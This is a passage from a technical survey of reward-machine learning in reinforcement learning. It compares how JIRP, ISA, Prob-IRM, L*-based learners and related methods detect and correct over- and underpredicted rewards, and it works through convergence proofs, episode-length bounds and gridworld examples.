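The calculation for the passage rests on several assumptions:

- The policy has settled, and the greedy action at every step of the detour leads back out.
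- The agent passes the mouth of the passage once per episode. Ten passes would make discovery up to ten times as likely.
- Every move succeeds. On a slippery floor, the agent could also stumble into the passage.
- Exploration is ε-greedy with a constant ε. Raising ε to 0.3 would bring the frequency up to about one episode in 2,400.

The first assumption fails early in training. When all estimates are 0 and the agent breaks ties at random, each move has a probability of 1/4 and the three-step detour 1/64. Basic JIRP returns the agent to this condition each time it resets the q-functions, so the agent explores widely again for a time. Transferring q-functions between equivalent states reduces that exploration.

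Xu and colleagues' convergence proof uses the same lower bound, ε divided by the number of actions, to show that any possible detour has a probability above zero, however small.

### Which errors the agents found

The results for ISA allow a rough check of this asymmetry. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues sort their stored counterexamples by the episode's status when the mismatch appeared. Some come from episodes that succeeded without the automaton reaching its accepting state, so the automaton underpredicted the reward. Others come from unfinished episodes. In tasks where the agent cannot fail irreversibly, ISA's automata have no state for failure, so a mismatch in an unfinished episode can only mean that the automaton reached its accepting state too early and overpredicted the reward.

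Two of their test environments have only tasks of this kind. In CraftWorld, a 39 × 39 grid, the agent must visit materials and tools in a required order. In WaterWorld, the agent steers a ball to touch moving balls of given colours in order. The table gives the average number of counterexamples used to learn the final automaton.

| Task | Underpredictions found | Overpredictions found |
|---|---|---|
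| CraftWorld, make a plank | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| CraftWorld, make shears | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| CraftWorld, get gold | 2.2 | 28.5 |
| WaterWorld, red–green–blue | 7.0 | 20.0 |
| WaterWorld, red–green–blue–cyan | 11.7 | 49.6 |

Every run must include at least one underprediction, because the initial automaton has no transitions and so cannot recognise the first success. In the gold task, the agents found about one more underprediction per run, compared with more than 28 overpredictions.

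Attraction to false reward is only one possible reason for this imbalance. ISA searches for the smallest automaton that fits, and small automata tend to accept too much. The agent in these runs also learned a separate policy for each transition of the automaton, so it pursued the events that counted as progress in the automaton. The counts also exclude underpredictions that nobody found.

Underpredictions make up a larger share in WaterWorld than in the gold task, probably because the balls move by themselves and produce combinations of events that the agent did not seek. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that this movement makes it easier to observe every combination, and they used a single environment for WaterWorld instead of a large set of grids.

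The agent may struggle to reach the goal even once. In an office task where the agent must visit four places in order, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues varied the maximum episode length and the number of grids. With 100 grids and at most 100 steps per episode, the agent reached the goal at least once in only 9 of 20 runs, and ISA never learned an automaton in the other 11. With ten grids, ISA rarely learned one, even when episodes could last 500 steps.

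Longer episodes and more grids usually made the counterexamples appear earlier in training, but they also slowed inference. For a task with both coffee and mail on 50 grids, the total time spent learning automata rose from about 8 seconds with 100-step episodes to 49 seconds with 500-step episodes.

### Guiding the agent towards counterexamples

Reward shaping gives the agent small extra rewards for progress, which Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compute from the automaton. Each state u has a potential Φ(u), equal to the number of states minus the distance from u to the accepting state. A move from u to u′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(u′) − Φ(u).

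The coffee automaton has four states, including one for failure. If distance is measured by the longest path without loops, the start has potential 2 and the state for having coffee has potential 3. With γ = 0.99, picking up the coffee earns 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. If distance is measured by the shortest path, the start also has potential 3, because some grids put the coffee and the office in the same cell and the automaton has a direct transition for that case. Picking up coffee elsewhere then earns 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03. Learning was faster with the longest-path distance.

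In the office gridworld, QRM converged faster with either kind of shaping than without. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues attribute this to better exploration, which led the agent to counterexamples earlier and left fewer corrections for late in training, when a reset sets the agent back most. In CraftWorld, the guided agents started more slowly but eventually learned to reach the goal sooner. In WaterWorld, guidance made almost no difference, perhaps because every episode starts from a random arrangement, so even an unguided agent sees a wide range of situations.

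This kind of shaping rewards progress through the current automaton, so it helps the agent test the automaton's existing transitions. It would not lead the agent to the manager's office, because a visit there does not count as progress in H. Potential-based shaping also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a fully trained agent would still go past the side passage.

In the coffee task, Parac and colleagues found that shaping sped up policy learning, but Prob-IRM needed only one round of reward machine learning with or without it. They think this is because the current version collects more traces before learning its first machine, so it relies less on shaping to produce informative counterexamples.

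### When a good policy produces poor data

The agent's behaviour biases the data both early and late in training. In the coffee task with breakable decorations, Parac and colleagues observed that a random policy breaks a decoration far more often than it delivers coffee. When they gave every example the same base weight, the first learned machine captured only the need to avoid decorations. The data became more informative as the agent learned to avoid them. Giving more weight to rarer outcomes made learning faster and more stable.

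Later, the agent may succeed too consistently. Parac and colleagues warn that a policy exploiting a given machine produces traces concentrated on near-optimal paths. The agent may collect successes along one path only, and lack the failures and unfinished attempts that the learner needs to identify intermediate states and alternative routes. ("Exploiting" here means using the machine to earn reward, whether or not the machine is wrong.)

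Prob-IRM addresses this by generating additional examples from the previous machine. It lists every path from the start to a final state, takes all subsequences of the events along each path, and uses that machine to label each one as a success, a failure or unfinished. A path with three transitions gives seven examples.

Parac and colleagues tested the idea on the four-colour WaterWorld task with a detector set to 80% confidence. They compared a version that left out the generated examples with one that gave them a quarter of the weight of observed examples. The agent converged substantially faster with the generated examples, but the comparison covers only one task at one noise level.

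Prob-IRM's detectors are unreliable, so it may ignore rare traces as noise. These generated examples preserve what it learned from earlier traces after the agent stops producing them. JIRP doesn't need them, because every new machine must agree with every stored counterexample, however rare. They also wouldn't help JIRP find an underprediction, because their labels come from the machine. A machine that wrongly gives no reward for a delivery to the manager would generate examples with the same mistake.

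## What the convergence proof guarantees and what it leaves uncorrected

If the agent keeps exploring at a constant rate, it will eventually carry its coffee to the manager's office. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes goes to infinity, provided that episodes are long enough and every inference returns a minimal consistent machine.

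The result covers overpredictions as well as underpredictions. Under these conditions, H eventually predicts the correct reward on every attainable label sequence. The gap J_H(π) − J_A(π) is then zero for every policy π, so no policy can exploit H.

### Why the learner stops changing its machine

The first half of the proof shows that JIRP infers only finitely many machines. It rests on four facts:

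- Every counterexample is new to the sample. The current H agrees with every trace in X, so a trace that contradicts H cannot already be in X.
- No hypothesis machine ever comes back. Once a trace has refuted a machine, that trace stays in X, and every later machine predicts it correctly.
- The machines never get smaller. Each new machine also agrees with the older sample, so if it had fewer states than its predecessor, the predecessor would not have been minimal.
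- No hypothesis machine has more states than A. The true machine agrees with every trace the environment produces, so it is always among the candidates. (If several machines encode the reward, A can be the smallest of them.)

Only finitely many machines have at most |A| states, and JIRP never uses the same one twice, so it must eventually stop inferring new ones.

In the coffee task, with labels c and o and rewards 0 and 1, there are 4 one-state machines and 256 two-state machines, so JIRP can go through at most 260. The run described earlier used five. In general, k states, L labels and R reward values allow (kR)^(kL) machines. The car task has three events and therefore eight possible labels, so four states already allow 8³² machines (about 8 × 10²⁸), which is finite but too many to put a useful limit on the number of corrections.

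The counting argument also requires a finite set of reward values. Xu and colleagues let a machine output any real number, so there are infinitely many machines with just one state. However, a true machine with finitely many states and labels can output only finitely many rewards, and the learner can restrict H's outputs to rewards it has seen. Random noise in the rewards would undermine this argument, because the same label sequence could then earn different rewards in different episodes, and no machine would be consistent with both traces.

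Machines learned by RPNI-RM, the state-merging method, can have more states than A, so the limit on size no longer applies. There are then infinitely many candidates, and the proof no longer rules out an endless series of larger and larger wrong machines.

Agreement with every stored trace matters just as much. Prob-IRM may leave a trace unexplained and take a penalty, and Parac and colleagues show that this can make it cycle between machines forever, even with perfect event detectors. In their example, the agent succeeds by reaching either of two places. The learner minimizes a score in which each transition in the machine adds 6 points, and the two kinds of success share 10 penalty points in proportion to how often each has occurred. A machine that covers both scores 12, while one that covers only the more frequent kind scores 6 plus a penalty of at most 5, so the learner always ignores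 the other kind. When the ignored kind becomes frequent enough, the learner switches to the machine that covers it, and later it switches back.

Parac and colleagues consider endless cycling unlikely in practice. In their example, triggering the tenth machine takes 7 new traces, while triggering the hundredth takes about 500 million.

### Why no attainable error survives

Suppose JIRP has inferred its last machine, H, but H and A still disagree on some attainable label sequence that fits into an episode. Because the agent explores ε-greedily, any trajectory that produces the sequence has probability at least some fixed p > 0 in every episode, whatever the agent has learned. The chance of missing the sequence in n consecutive episodes is therefore at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

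When the trajectory occurs, its trace contradicts H, and JIRP infers another machine. But H was assumed to be the last machine inferred, so H and A cannot disagree on any such sequence.

This argument fails if exploration fades too quickly. Suppose ε = 1/n in episode n, and the agent passes the mouth of the manager's side passage once per episode. It then makes the three non-greedy moves to the office with probability (1/(4n))³. Summed over all episodes, this comes to less than 2%, so the agent will most likely never make the delivery, and the underprediction will stay in H forever.

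With a correct H and constant exploration, the rest of the proof follows from the convergence of ordinary Q-learning. The reward is Markovian over pairs (s, v) of environment state and machine state, and QRM updates every machine state on every step, so each pair receives infinitely many updates. Inflated estimates that JIRP carried over from a wrong machine do not change the limit, because Q-learning converges to the same values from any starting point.

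H may still output false rewards for pairs that no trajectory can reach. QRM trains on those rewards too, but they never affect an estimate that the agent uses, because reachable pairs lead only to reachable pairs.

### How long an episode has to be

H and A might disagree only on label sequences that are longer than an episode, and then no counterexample would ever appear. To exclude this case, Xu and colleagues require an episode length of at least

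2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1,

where |M| is the number of states in the environment and |A| the number of states in the true machine. For the 108-cell office grid and the two-state coffee machine, this is 2¹⁰⁹ × 3 − 1, or about 1.9 × 10³³ steps. Xu and colleagues' office episodes had 1,000 steps. At a billion steps per second, a single episode of the required length would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ years.

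The exponential comes from the deterministic automaton used to describe the attainable label sequences. The same labels can leave the agent in any of several cells, so each state of the automaton is a set of cells, and 108 cells have 2¹⁰⁸ subsets. Combining this automaton with a reward machine gives up to 2^|M| · (|A| + 1) states, including an extra state for wrong rewards. By a standard theorem, two different deterministic automata with m and n states differ on some sequence of at most m + n − 1 symbols. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), which extends JIRP to agents that are unsure of the labels, keeps the exponential condition and also requires the agent's estimate of the labels to become correct after finitely many episodes.

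A much smaller number is enough, because *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) bounds the length of the shortest disagreement by the number of environment states multiplied by the number of states in each of the two machines. The paper credits Neider and colleagues with an earlier bound of the same form. In the coffee task, this bound is 108 × 2 × 2 = 432 steps.

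The argument removes loops from a trajectory on which H and A first disagree at the last step. If the same combination of the agent's cell, H's state and A's state occurs before two different steps, everything between the two occurrences can be deleted. The agent can still follow the shortened route, because what can happen next depends only on its cell. Both machines also reach the last step in the same states as before, so they still disagree there. Once no combination repeats, the trajectory has at most 432 steps.

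With this bound, the 1,000-step episodes are long enough for the coffee delivery but still too short for the longest office errand, which has four stops. The true machine for that errand needs at least four states, which gives 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728 steps. The Minecraft grid has 441 cells, so even a one-state machine would need more than the 400 steps that Xu and colleagues allowed.

These are worst cases, and real disagreements tend to show up much sooner. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) study a related problem in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, where the learner sees an optimal agent's choices but not its rewards. They also use loop-cutting to prove that label sequences of length |S| · u² are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of states allowed in the machine. In three of their examples, far shorter sequences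 were enough to recover the true machine's structure, apart from the names of its states.

| Task | Environment states | Machine states | Length the theorem requires | Length used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 |
| The same patrol with hallways | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 |
| Stack three blocks in a series of arrangements | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 |

An error that first appears after step 1,000 also cannot cause a false prediction within a 1,000-step episode. It would matter if someone later ran the agent for longer.

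### What "in the limit" leaves open

The theorem sets no limit on how long H can take to become correct. The proof requires only that each trajectory have a positive probability, which can be tiny. With ε = 0.1, four actions and moves that always succeed, the proof's lower bound on the probability of a particular 432-step trajectory is 0.025⁴³², or about 10⁻⁶⁹².

The theorem also does not limit how much reward the agent loses before it converges. An agent that loses 4 units of reward per episode and takes 64,000 episodes to find the manager's reward will lose about 256,000 units before finding it. Correcting an overprediction requires at least one episode in which the prediction was wrong. The car has to drive through an intersection to learn that doing so forfeits the reward, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a road.

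The learner also gets no signal that it has finished. A long run without counterexamples could mean that H is right or that the agent has not yet tried the relevant detour. If someone turns off exploration too early and deploys the agent, any remaining error in H goes uncorrected.

Xu and colleagues' experiments used shorter episodes than the theorem requires and did not ensure that the machines were minimal. JIRP still converged, which is evidence that the method tolerates departures from the theorem's conditions on tasks of that size. This does not guarantee convergence on larger tasks.

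### Sequences that the environment never produces

Even when a learner meets every condition of the theorem, H has to agree with A only on attainable label sequences and may output anything on all others.

The car experiment produced a machine of this kind. The true machine has separate states for a car on a priority road, a car driving on an ordinary road, and a car that has stopped on an ordinary road, plus a sink for violations. JIRP's final machine differed from it only on label sequences that cannot occur on the map. For instance, the car cannot reach B before passing the intersections on the shortest route, so a machine may output any reward for an earlier arrival, although that reward would matter on a map where B was closer.

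Suppose the coffee machine in the coffee task dispenses one cup per episode and then switches off, so that the event c can occur only once. Reward machines 1 to 4 in the earlier table differ only in how they treat a second c, so they all give the correct reward on every attainable sequence. JIRP may learn machine 2, which rewards every repeat visit to the coffee machine, and no amount of training will produce a counterexample. If the agent then moves to a building where the coffee machine stays on, the agent can collect predicted reward by repeatedly stepping on and off the coffee machine's cell.

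Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give an example in which the learner leaves out part of the task. In one of their office grids, the agent cannot reach the office without crossing a coffee cell. If ISA trains on this grid alone, it learns an automaton that counts any arrival at the office as success and ignores coffee. Parac and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that Prob-IRM has the same weakness, as do methods that learn minimal machines, including JIRP.

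The omission does no harm in that grid, but no observation there can show that coffee is required, because "reach the office" and "bring coffee to the office" predict the same rewards on every trajectory.

Shehab and colleagues use the term partial reachability for the underlying problem, which is that the agent may never use some of the machine's transitions in a given environment. Their algorithm recovers a machine only up to an equivalence class, the set of machines that lead to the same optimal behaviour in that environment. In one block-stacking task, the robot must avoid a forbidden arrangement. Once it has either succeeded or broken this rule, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random, and an observer of its choices cannot tell success from failure. More than 1,000 machine structures with up to four states fit the data. JIRP observes rewards as well as labels, which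 would separate these two outcomes, but it gets no rewards to learn from for sequences that never occur.

### When the layout changes

Suppose the route to the office through the coffee cell takes eight moves, and a new door then puts the office three moves from the start. The reward is still 1 only for a delivery with coffee. The learned machine ignores coffee, so it now predicts a reward of 1 for walking straight to the office through the new door, when the actual reward is 0.

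The machine's error has no effect until the agent learns or plans a new route. The agent learned its old policy when the door was a wall, so if it keeps that policy, it still walks through the coffee cell and makes a proper delivery.

An agent that retrains on the machine's own output, as Prob-IRM's agent does, will find the shortcut. If the predicted success ends the episode and γ = 0.9, the shortcut's return under H is 0.9² = 0.81, and the old route's is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. The agent switches to the shortcut, and its real return falls from 0.48 to 0. The error, which no policy could exploit in the old building, is now an overprediction that the best policy under H exploits in every episode.

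JIRP can repair this if it keeps exploring and observing real rewards. The first visit to the office without coffee produces the trace (o; 0), which contradicts H. The old counterexamples remain valid because the rule connecting labels to rewards has not changed. The theorem then applies to the new building, with a larger set of attainable sequences. Its guarantee does not cover an agent whose designers froze the machine before the move.

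### Training on many layouts

One remedy is to make more label sequences attainable during training. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained ISA on 50 randomly generated office grids, running one episode in each grid in turn and learning a single automaton for all of them. If even one grid has an open route to the office, ISA can discover that coffee matters.

For the theorem, the set of grids is like one large environment in which each episode starts in one of the grids. The learned machine must agree with A on every sequence attainable in at least one grid, but it can still be wrong on sequences that no grid allows.

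Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out that a randomly generated set of grids may not contain every relevant case. One such case is a grid where a coffee machine and the office share a cell, so both events occur on the same step. Their grids have two coffee machines, one office and 108 cells. If the generator places these uniformly, about one grid in 54 contains the overlap, and about 60% of 50-grid sets include at least one such grid. In the other 40%, the learner gets no examples of the combined label, so nothing in its data determines how the learned machine should treat it.

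A designer who knows the task can do better by choosing the grids by hand. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that in a gridworld without irreversible failures, one suitable grid for each path to success is enough. They used random grids to keep their own knowledge of the answer out of the test. A designer who could list every path would also be close to writing the automaton directly, which is the work learning was meant to save.

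More layouts also leave fewer episodes for each, so rare detours are even harder to find. The reward rule must be the same in every building, or traces from different buildings will conflict and no machine over these labels will fit them all.

### Negative examples

The other remedy gives the learner label sequences that the environment cannot produce. Researchers call these negative examples, in contrast to the positive examples that the agent observes.

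Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show why positive examples may not be enough. Suppose the agent can detect an additional event g, which occurs exactly when it completes the task. The smallest automaton that fits every observed trace signals success when g occurs. It predicts perfectly, but it contains nothing about coffee or the office, so it cannot guide the agent. A negative example consisting of g alone would refute it, but the agent can never observe one. The agent would have to work out that g cannot occur by itself. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest that better exploration and a learned model of the environment's transitions could help.

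Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, generate negative examples automatically. Their method, DeepSynth, learns an automaton that describes the order in which the agent meets objects or events. A single state that accepts everything would always fit, so DeepSynth checks each candidate automaton as follows:

1. It lists the event sequences of length l that the automaton allows.
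2. It picks out those that do not appear anywhere in the observed traces.
3. It adds constraints that forbid these sequences, and searches for a new automaton.

The default is l = 2. In the grid where the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, suppose the only observed sequence is c o. The one-state automaton also allows c c, o c and o o, so the check forbids all three. The smallest remaining automaton is a chain of three states, with c leading to the second and o to the third. The automaton now includes coffee, although no observed failure showed that coffee was necessary.

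A short l can miss dependencies that span more events. In the patrol with hallways from Shehab and colleagues, an agent repeatedly visits rooms A, B, C and D in order and crosses a hallway H between rooms. Every room appears in the traces both just before and just after the hallway (A H, H B, B H, H C and so on), so a two-state automaton that alternates between "some room" and "hallway" passes the check at l = 2, although it has lost the order of the rooms. At l = 3 the check finds that the automaton allows A H C, which never occurs in the patrol, and forbids it.

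Raising l makes the automaton follow the traces more closely but also increases the number of sequences to consider. Six events form 36 sequences of length two and 7,776 of length five. Parac and colleagues discuss the same technique as a possible extension of Prob-IRM and warn that the right l depends on the task and is not easy to choose. They think a more general solution may need an explicit causal model of how events depend on one another.

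DeepSynth's check also treats sequences the agent has not tried yet as if they were impossible. In an open building, an agent that has never visited the office twice in a row would supply o o as a negative example, although it could produce that sequence in two or three moves. Later traces can correct this, but only if the agent's behaviour produces them.

A negative example for a reward machine would also have to specify a reward. The cautious choice is to give an office visit without coffee zero reward, and in the building with the new door this prevents the exploitation described above. But the evidence from the old building fits the rule "reach the office" equally well. If that is the real rule, the cautious machine underpredicts the shortcut's reward, and the agent keeps taking the eight-move route for a return of 0.48. It can discover only by exploring that the shortcut would return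 0.81.

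## Other ways to detect that the automaton is wrong

JIRP compares rewards, so it learns nothing about its machine from an episode in which the machine and the environment both give zero. Most episodes early in training are like this. Other learners use different evidence, such as whether the task has succeeded or failed, the result of a deliberate experiment, or which event comes next. Their tests catch some errors earlier than a reward comparison would, but miss others.

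### Success and failure flags

ISA needs an environment that reports after every step whether the agent has reached the goal, hit a dead end, or neither. In the office gridworld, breaking a decoration is a dead end. Besides its accepting state for success, ISA's automaton has a rejecting state for failure, and it never leaves either one. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues define three kinds of mismatch:

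- The agent reaches the goal, but the automaton is not in its accepting state.
- The agent hits a dead end, but the automaton is not in its rejecting state.
- The episode is still going, but the automaton is in its accepting or rejecting state.

ISA checks for these mismatches on the agent's first observation and after every move. When a move produces one, ISA ends the episode and relearns the automaton, whereas JIRP lets the episode finish and stores the whole trace. Stopping early gives ISA shorter traces, which make inference faster, but the agent loses the rest of the episode. For example, an agent stopped at the office without coffee cannot go on to fetch some and deliver it.

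The rejecting state can let ISA detect an underprediction before the agent earns the missing reward. If the automaton wrongly treats a visit to the mail room as a failure, ISA detects the error as soon as the agent enters the mail room and the episode continues. An equivalent reward machine would output 0 for the rest of the episode, so JIRP would detect the error only if the agent went on to deliver coffee.

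An earlier ISA paper, *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019), gives an idea of how often each flag matters. It reports how many traces ISA needed for its final automaton, averaged over ten runs, when agents were trained on 100 random office grids.

| Task | Successes | Dead ends | Unfinished episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
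| Deliver coffee and mail | 5.5 | 9.9 | 19.1 |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | 1.7 | 11.6 | 19.2 |

About a third of the traces ended at a broken decoration. The environment gave no reward in these episodes, and the automaton had not reached its accepting state before the last step, so comparing rewards would usually have found no error. ISA learns from the flag which events end the task in failure, and its reward shaping can then subtract 100 whenever the automaton enters the rejecting state.

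The 2019 version of ISA also treats it as a counterexample when the automaton has two possible next states. This happens, for example, if one transition out of a state requires coffee, another requires mail, and the agent reaches a cell containing both. The later version doesn't need this check because it only considers automata whose transitions are mutually exclusive.

None of these tests checks the size of the reward. The QRM version of ISA assumes that the environment gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent has delivered coffee both to the ordinary office, for a reward of 1, and to the manager's office, for a reward of 5. Both count as successes, so QRM trains on a reward of 1 for each, and the agent has no reason to prefer the manager's office even though it has already received the 5. JIRP would correct its machine after the first delivery to the manager's office.

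ISA also cannot detect penalties that do not end the episode. If crossing the lobby carries a penalty of 2 but the episode continues, the agent will cross it whenever that is the shortest route. Before discounting, each such delivery is worth 1 under the automaton but actually earns −1. The flags never contradict the automaton, so ISA never corrects this exploit. The QRM version was not designed for this class of task, but the algorithm would not warn a user who applied it there.

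### What ISA's theorem proves

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that ISA relearns its automaton only finitely many times if it chooses from a finite set of candidates. The proof reuses a step from the JIRP proof. A refuted automaton can never return, because every later automaton must fit the counterexample that refuted it.

The theorem does not cover exploration. The series of automata also ends if the agent never produces the trace that would refute a wrong one, so the theorem does not show that the last automaton is correct, how long it takes to appear, or that the agent's policy is any good.

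It also assumes that the candidates include a correct automaton. ISA limits the number of transitions between any two states, and each transition's condition is a conjunction such as "coffee and not office". Suppose the limit is one, as in the 2019 experiments, and the task succeeds when the agent presses either button a or button b. A conjunction that holds for a alone and for b alone cannot require either button, so it also holds when there is no event. No automaton within the limit can therefore fit three traces that begin alike and end with a, with b and with no event, where the first two are successes and the third is unfinished. Extra states don't help, but ISA's inference loop would keep adding them forever. In the later experiments, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues stopped each inference after two hours.

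### Asking questions by acting

JIRP and ISA detect an error only when the agent happens to produce a history that contradicts the automaton. A learner based on Angluin's L* also chooses its own experiments. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) uses L* to learn an automaton that accepts exactly the histories whose last step earned a reward.

To find out whether a particular history earns a reward (a membership query), the agent tries to produce that history. For an equivalence query, the learner first searches its stored traces for one that contradicts the current automaton. If it finds none, the agent continues ordinary reinforcement learning until a contradiction turns up or time runs out, so an equivalence query can never confirm that the automaton is correct.

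The coffee task shows what the membership queries add. For simplicity, assume the automaton reads only the events c and o. L* first queries each event alone. Neither earns a reward, so the first automaton has one state and never predicts a reward. The first delivery, c o, contradicts it. Since o alone earns no reward, visiting the coffee machine must have changed what the next office visit earns. L* now queries each history both as it stands and with an extra o at the end.

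| History | Reward now? | Reward after one more o? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| o | no | no |
| c | no | yes |
| c c | no | yes |
| c o | yes | no, because the episode is over |

L* merges histories with the same answers into one state, which gives a correct automaton with three states: no coffee, coffee, and just delivered. To fill in the table, the agent had to produce o o and c c o, the same two sequences that refuted JIRP's machines 5 and 2 in the earlier example. JIRP could use this evidence only after adopting a machine with a false reward, whereas L* collected it first and never proposed an automaton that overpredicted.

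The method needs far more queries when the automaton reads every state and action. In Gaon and Brafman's version, each letter is a state of the environment together with the last action. An office with 108 cells and four actions therefore has up to 432 letters instead of two, and L* needs answers for every letter in every state of the automaton.

### Marking a history negative after k failures

An agent may fail to produce the history that L* queries. Gaon and Brafman prove that their method converges to an optimal policy, but the proof assumes that the agent keeps trying until it succeeds. In their implementation, the agent stops after k attempts and records the answer as "no reward".

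This can put a false answer into the data. In their robot gridworld, each move has its intended effect with probability 0.6. If a query requires ten such moves in a row, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 1 in 165. With k = 100, the agent fails all 100 attempts with probability 0.55, so a history that earns a reward is more likely than not to enter the table as one that doesn't.

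A false "no" directly makes the automaton underpredict the reward for a history, which removes the agent's reason to try that history again. It can also cause an overprediction. If it makes two different histories look alike, L* merges them into one state, and the automaton may then predict a reward for one that only the other can earn. The agent may later contradict the automaton by earning the missing reward, but Gaon and Brafman's published algorithm has no step that changes the old answer in the table. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues warn that wrong guesses are especially likely in large environments, where the agent has seen only a small share of the possible traces.

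Some such limit is still necessary, because L* also queries histories that cannot occur. In the table above, c o o would require another move after the episode has ended, so an agent with no limit would keep trying to produce it forever.

The rule can prevent the overgeneral automata that minimal learners produce. In the building where the only route to the office crosses the coffee machine's cell, L* would query o alone. The agent would fail k times to reach the office without getting coffee and record "no reward", so the automaton would require coffee. This is the same cautious guess as adding a negative example, and it has the same risk of being wrong.

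Gaon and Brafman's experiments show that L*'s performance depends heavily on whether the agent can answer its queries. They first used a bandit problem, in which the agent only chooses among several arms and earns a reward for certain sequences of choices. Any query is easy to answer there, and L* did much better than EDSM, a state-merging method.

The robot gridworld gave mixed results over 25 million steps. When the robot earned a reward for picking fruit after cleaning all the stains, L* with the learning algorithm R-max made no significant progress. Gaon and Brafman attribute this to a shortage of usable traces, which led to a large automaton fitted to that map. When the reward required only that the previous two actions were moves to the right, L* reached the optimal policy after about 10 million steps, while EDSM got stuck on a worse one. Gaon and Brafman conclude that L* suits short,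 simple reward rules.

### Training the agent to answer

AFRAI-RL, the 2020 algorithm by Xu and colleagues, gives the agent an incentive to answer membership queries. For each query, it builds a small query machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent produces the next label in the requested sequence. It trains one set of q-functions on these rewards and a second set on the actual task. The episodes run with the second set serve as the equivalence query.

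AFRAI-RL's queries include rewards, so one query might be whether the labels c o earn the rewards 0 1. If the agent produces the labels and receives different rewards, the answer is no. If it cannot produce them within C episodes, the answer is also no, but AFRAI-RL keeps a list of these guesses. When a later episode begins with one of the listed sequences, the algorithm changes the answer to yes and checks its table again. This corrects the kind of false answer that Gaon and Brafman's rule can leave in place, but only if the sequence occurs later, when the agent is no longer rewarded for producing it.

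The query machine can itself reward the wrong behaviour, because it ignores any label that is not the next one on its list. Suppose AFRAI-RL makes a query about visiting the office without coffee, and the shortest route crosses the coffee machine's cell. The agent gets the full reward on either route, so discounting favours the shorter one. But that route produces the sequence c o, which does not answer the query. The agent must then find the longer route by random exploration before the C episodes run out.

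Xu and colleagues compared AFRAI-RL with the SAT-based version of JIRP on five tasks, with C = 500 and ten runs per task. The letters in the table are places that the agent must visit in order.

| Task | Training steps available | AFRAI-RL converged after | JIRP converged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: a, b, a, c | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | did not converge |
| Office: b, c, a, then the same again | 2,000,000 | 1,800,000 | did not converge |
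| Office: c, b, a, b, c, a | 6,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Minecraft: hammer | 400,000 | 190,000 | did not converge |
| Minecraft: spear | 250,000 | 170,000 | did not converge |

On the one task that both solved, AFRAI-RL needed 4.0 million steps and JIRP needed 4.5 million, a reduction of 11%. The paper's introduction says AFRAI-RL converged at least 88.8% faster, but that figure appears to be the ratio of the two step counts. JIRP's four failures show only that it was too slow for the time available. It succeeded on the task that allowed by far the most training, and in its own Minecraft experiments, where it used state merging, it needed up to 400,000 steps. The results suggest that asking questions speeds up learning, but they don't show how often either agent pursued false reward while learning.

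### Known dynamics and an expert's estimate

An agent that knows the environment's transition probabilities can plan how to answer membership queries. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent knows all of these probabilities and has to learn only the rewards. For each query, the model checker Storm computes either the strategy most likely to produce the requested sequence or the one that needs the fewest steps on average. The agent can reset the environment whenever an attempt fails.

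If the best strategy succeeds with probability α, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. Since the model checker calculates α, it can also distinguish an impossible sequence (α = 0) from an unlikely one, which Gaon and Brafman's agent cannot do by counting failures. Even so, the three test problems required between 835 and 6,060 membership queries on average.

Once L* proposes a reward machine H, the agent follows the best policy under H. Rens and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, this policy either earns the average reward per step that H predicts or produces a counterexample. In the proof, they track the environment, H and the true machine together. In the long run, the agent either reaches a step where the two machines give different rewards or settles into a set of situations where they always agree. In the second case, it earns exactly what H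 predicts, so no policy can exploit H forever without exposing the error.

The theorem does not rule out underprediction, since H may correctly predict the modest reward of its own best policy and miss a better one. To deal with this, Rens and colleagues ask a domain expert for an average reward that the agent should be able to reach. If the best policy under H is worth less than this, H must be wrong, even though no trace contradicts it yet. The agent then acts at random until it finds a counterexample.

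In the building with the manager's office, the expert could set a target just above what the ordinary delivery earns. H would fall short of it, and the agent would then choose at random among its four moves and the reset. From the mouth of the side passage, it would take the three moves to the manager's office with probability (1/5)³, or 1 in 125, compared with 1 in 64,000 when it mostly follows its policy. But it would reach the passage with coffee less often, because it would have to get there by chance.

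Rens and colleagues prove that the agent eventually gets a machine whose best policy meets the target, provided that the target is achievable. The proof doesn't guarantee more reward than the target. In one test, a robot fetched mail and doughnuts for the occupants of two offices. The target was a reward of 0.3 per step and the true optimum was 0.383, so the agent could have kept a wrong machine that left its reward up to 22% below the optimum. If the target is too high, the agent keeps searching for counterexamples even when H is correct.

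### Predicting the next event

LRM, a 2019 method by Toro Icarte and colleagues, tests a learned machine without looking at rewards. It is for agents that cannot see the full state of the environment, so the machine has to serve as memory. For each machine state and label, LRM records which labels have come next. If a new next label is not among them, the current machine may be wrong, so LRM adds the trace to its data and searches for a better machine.

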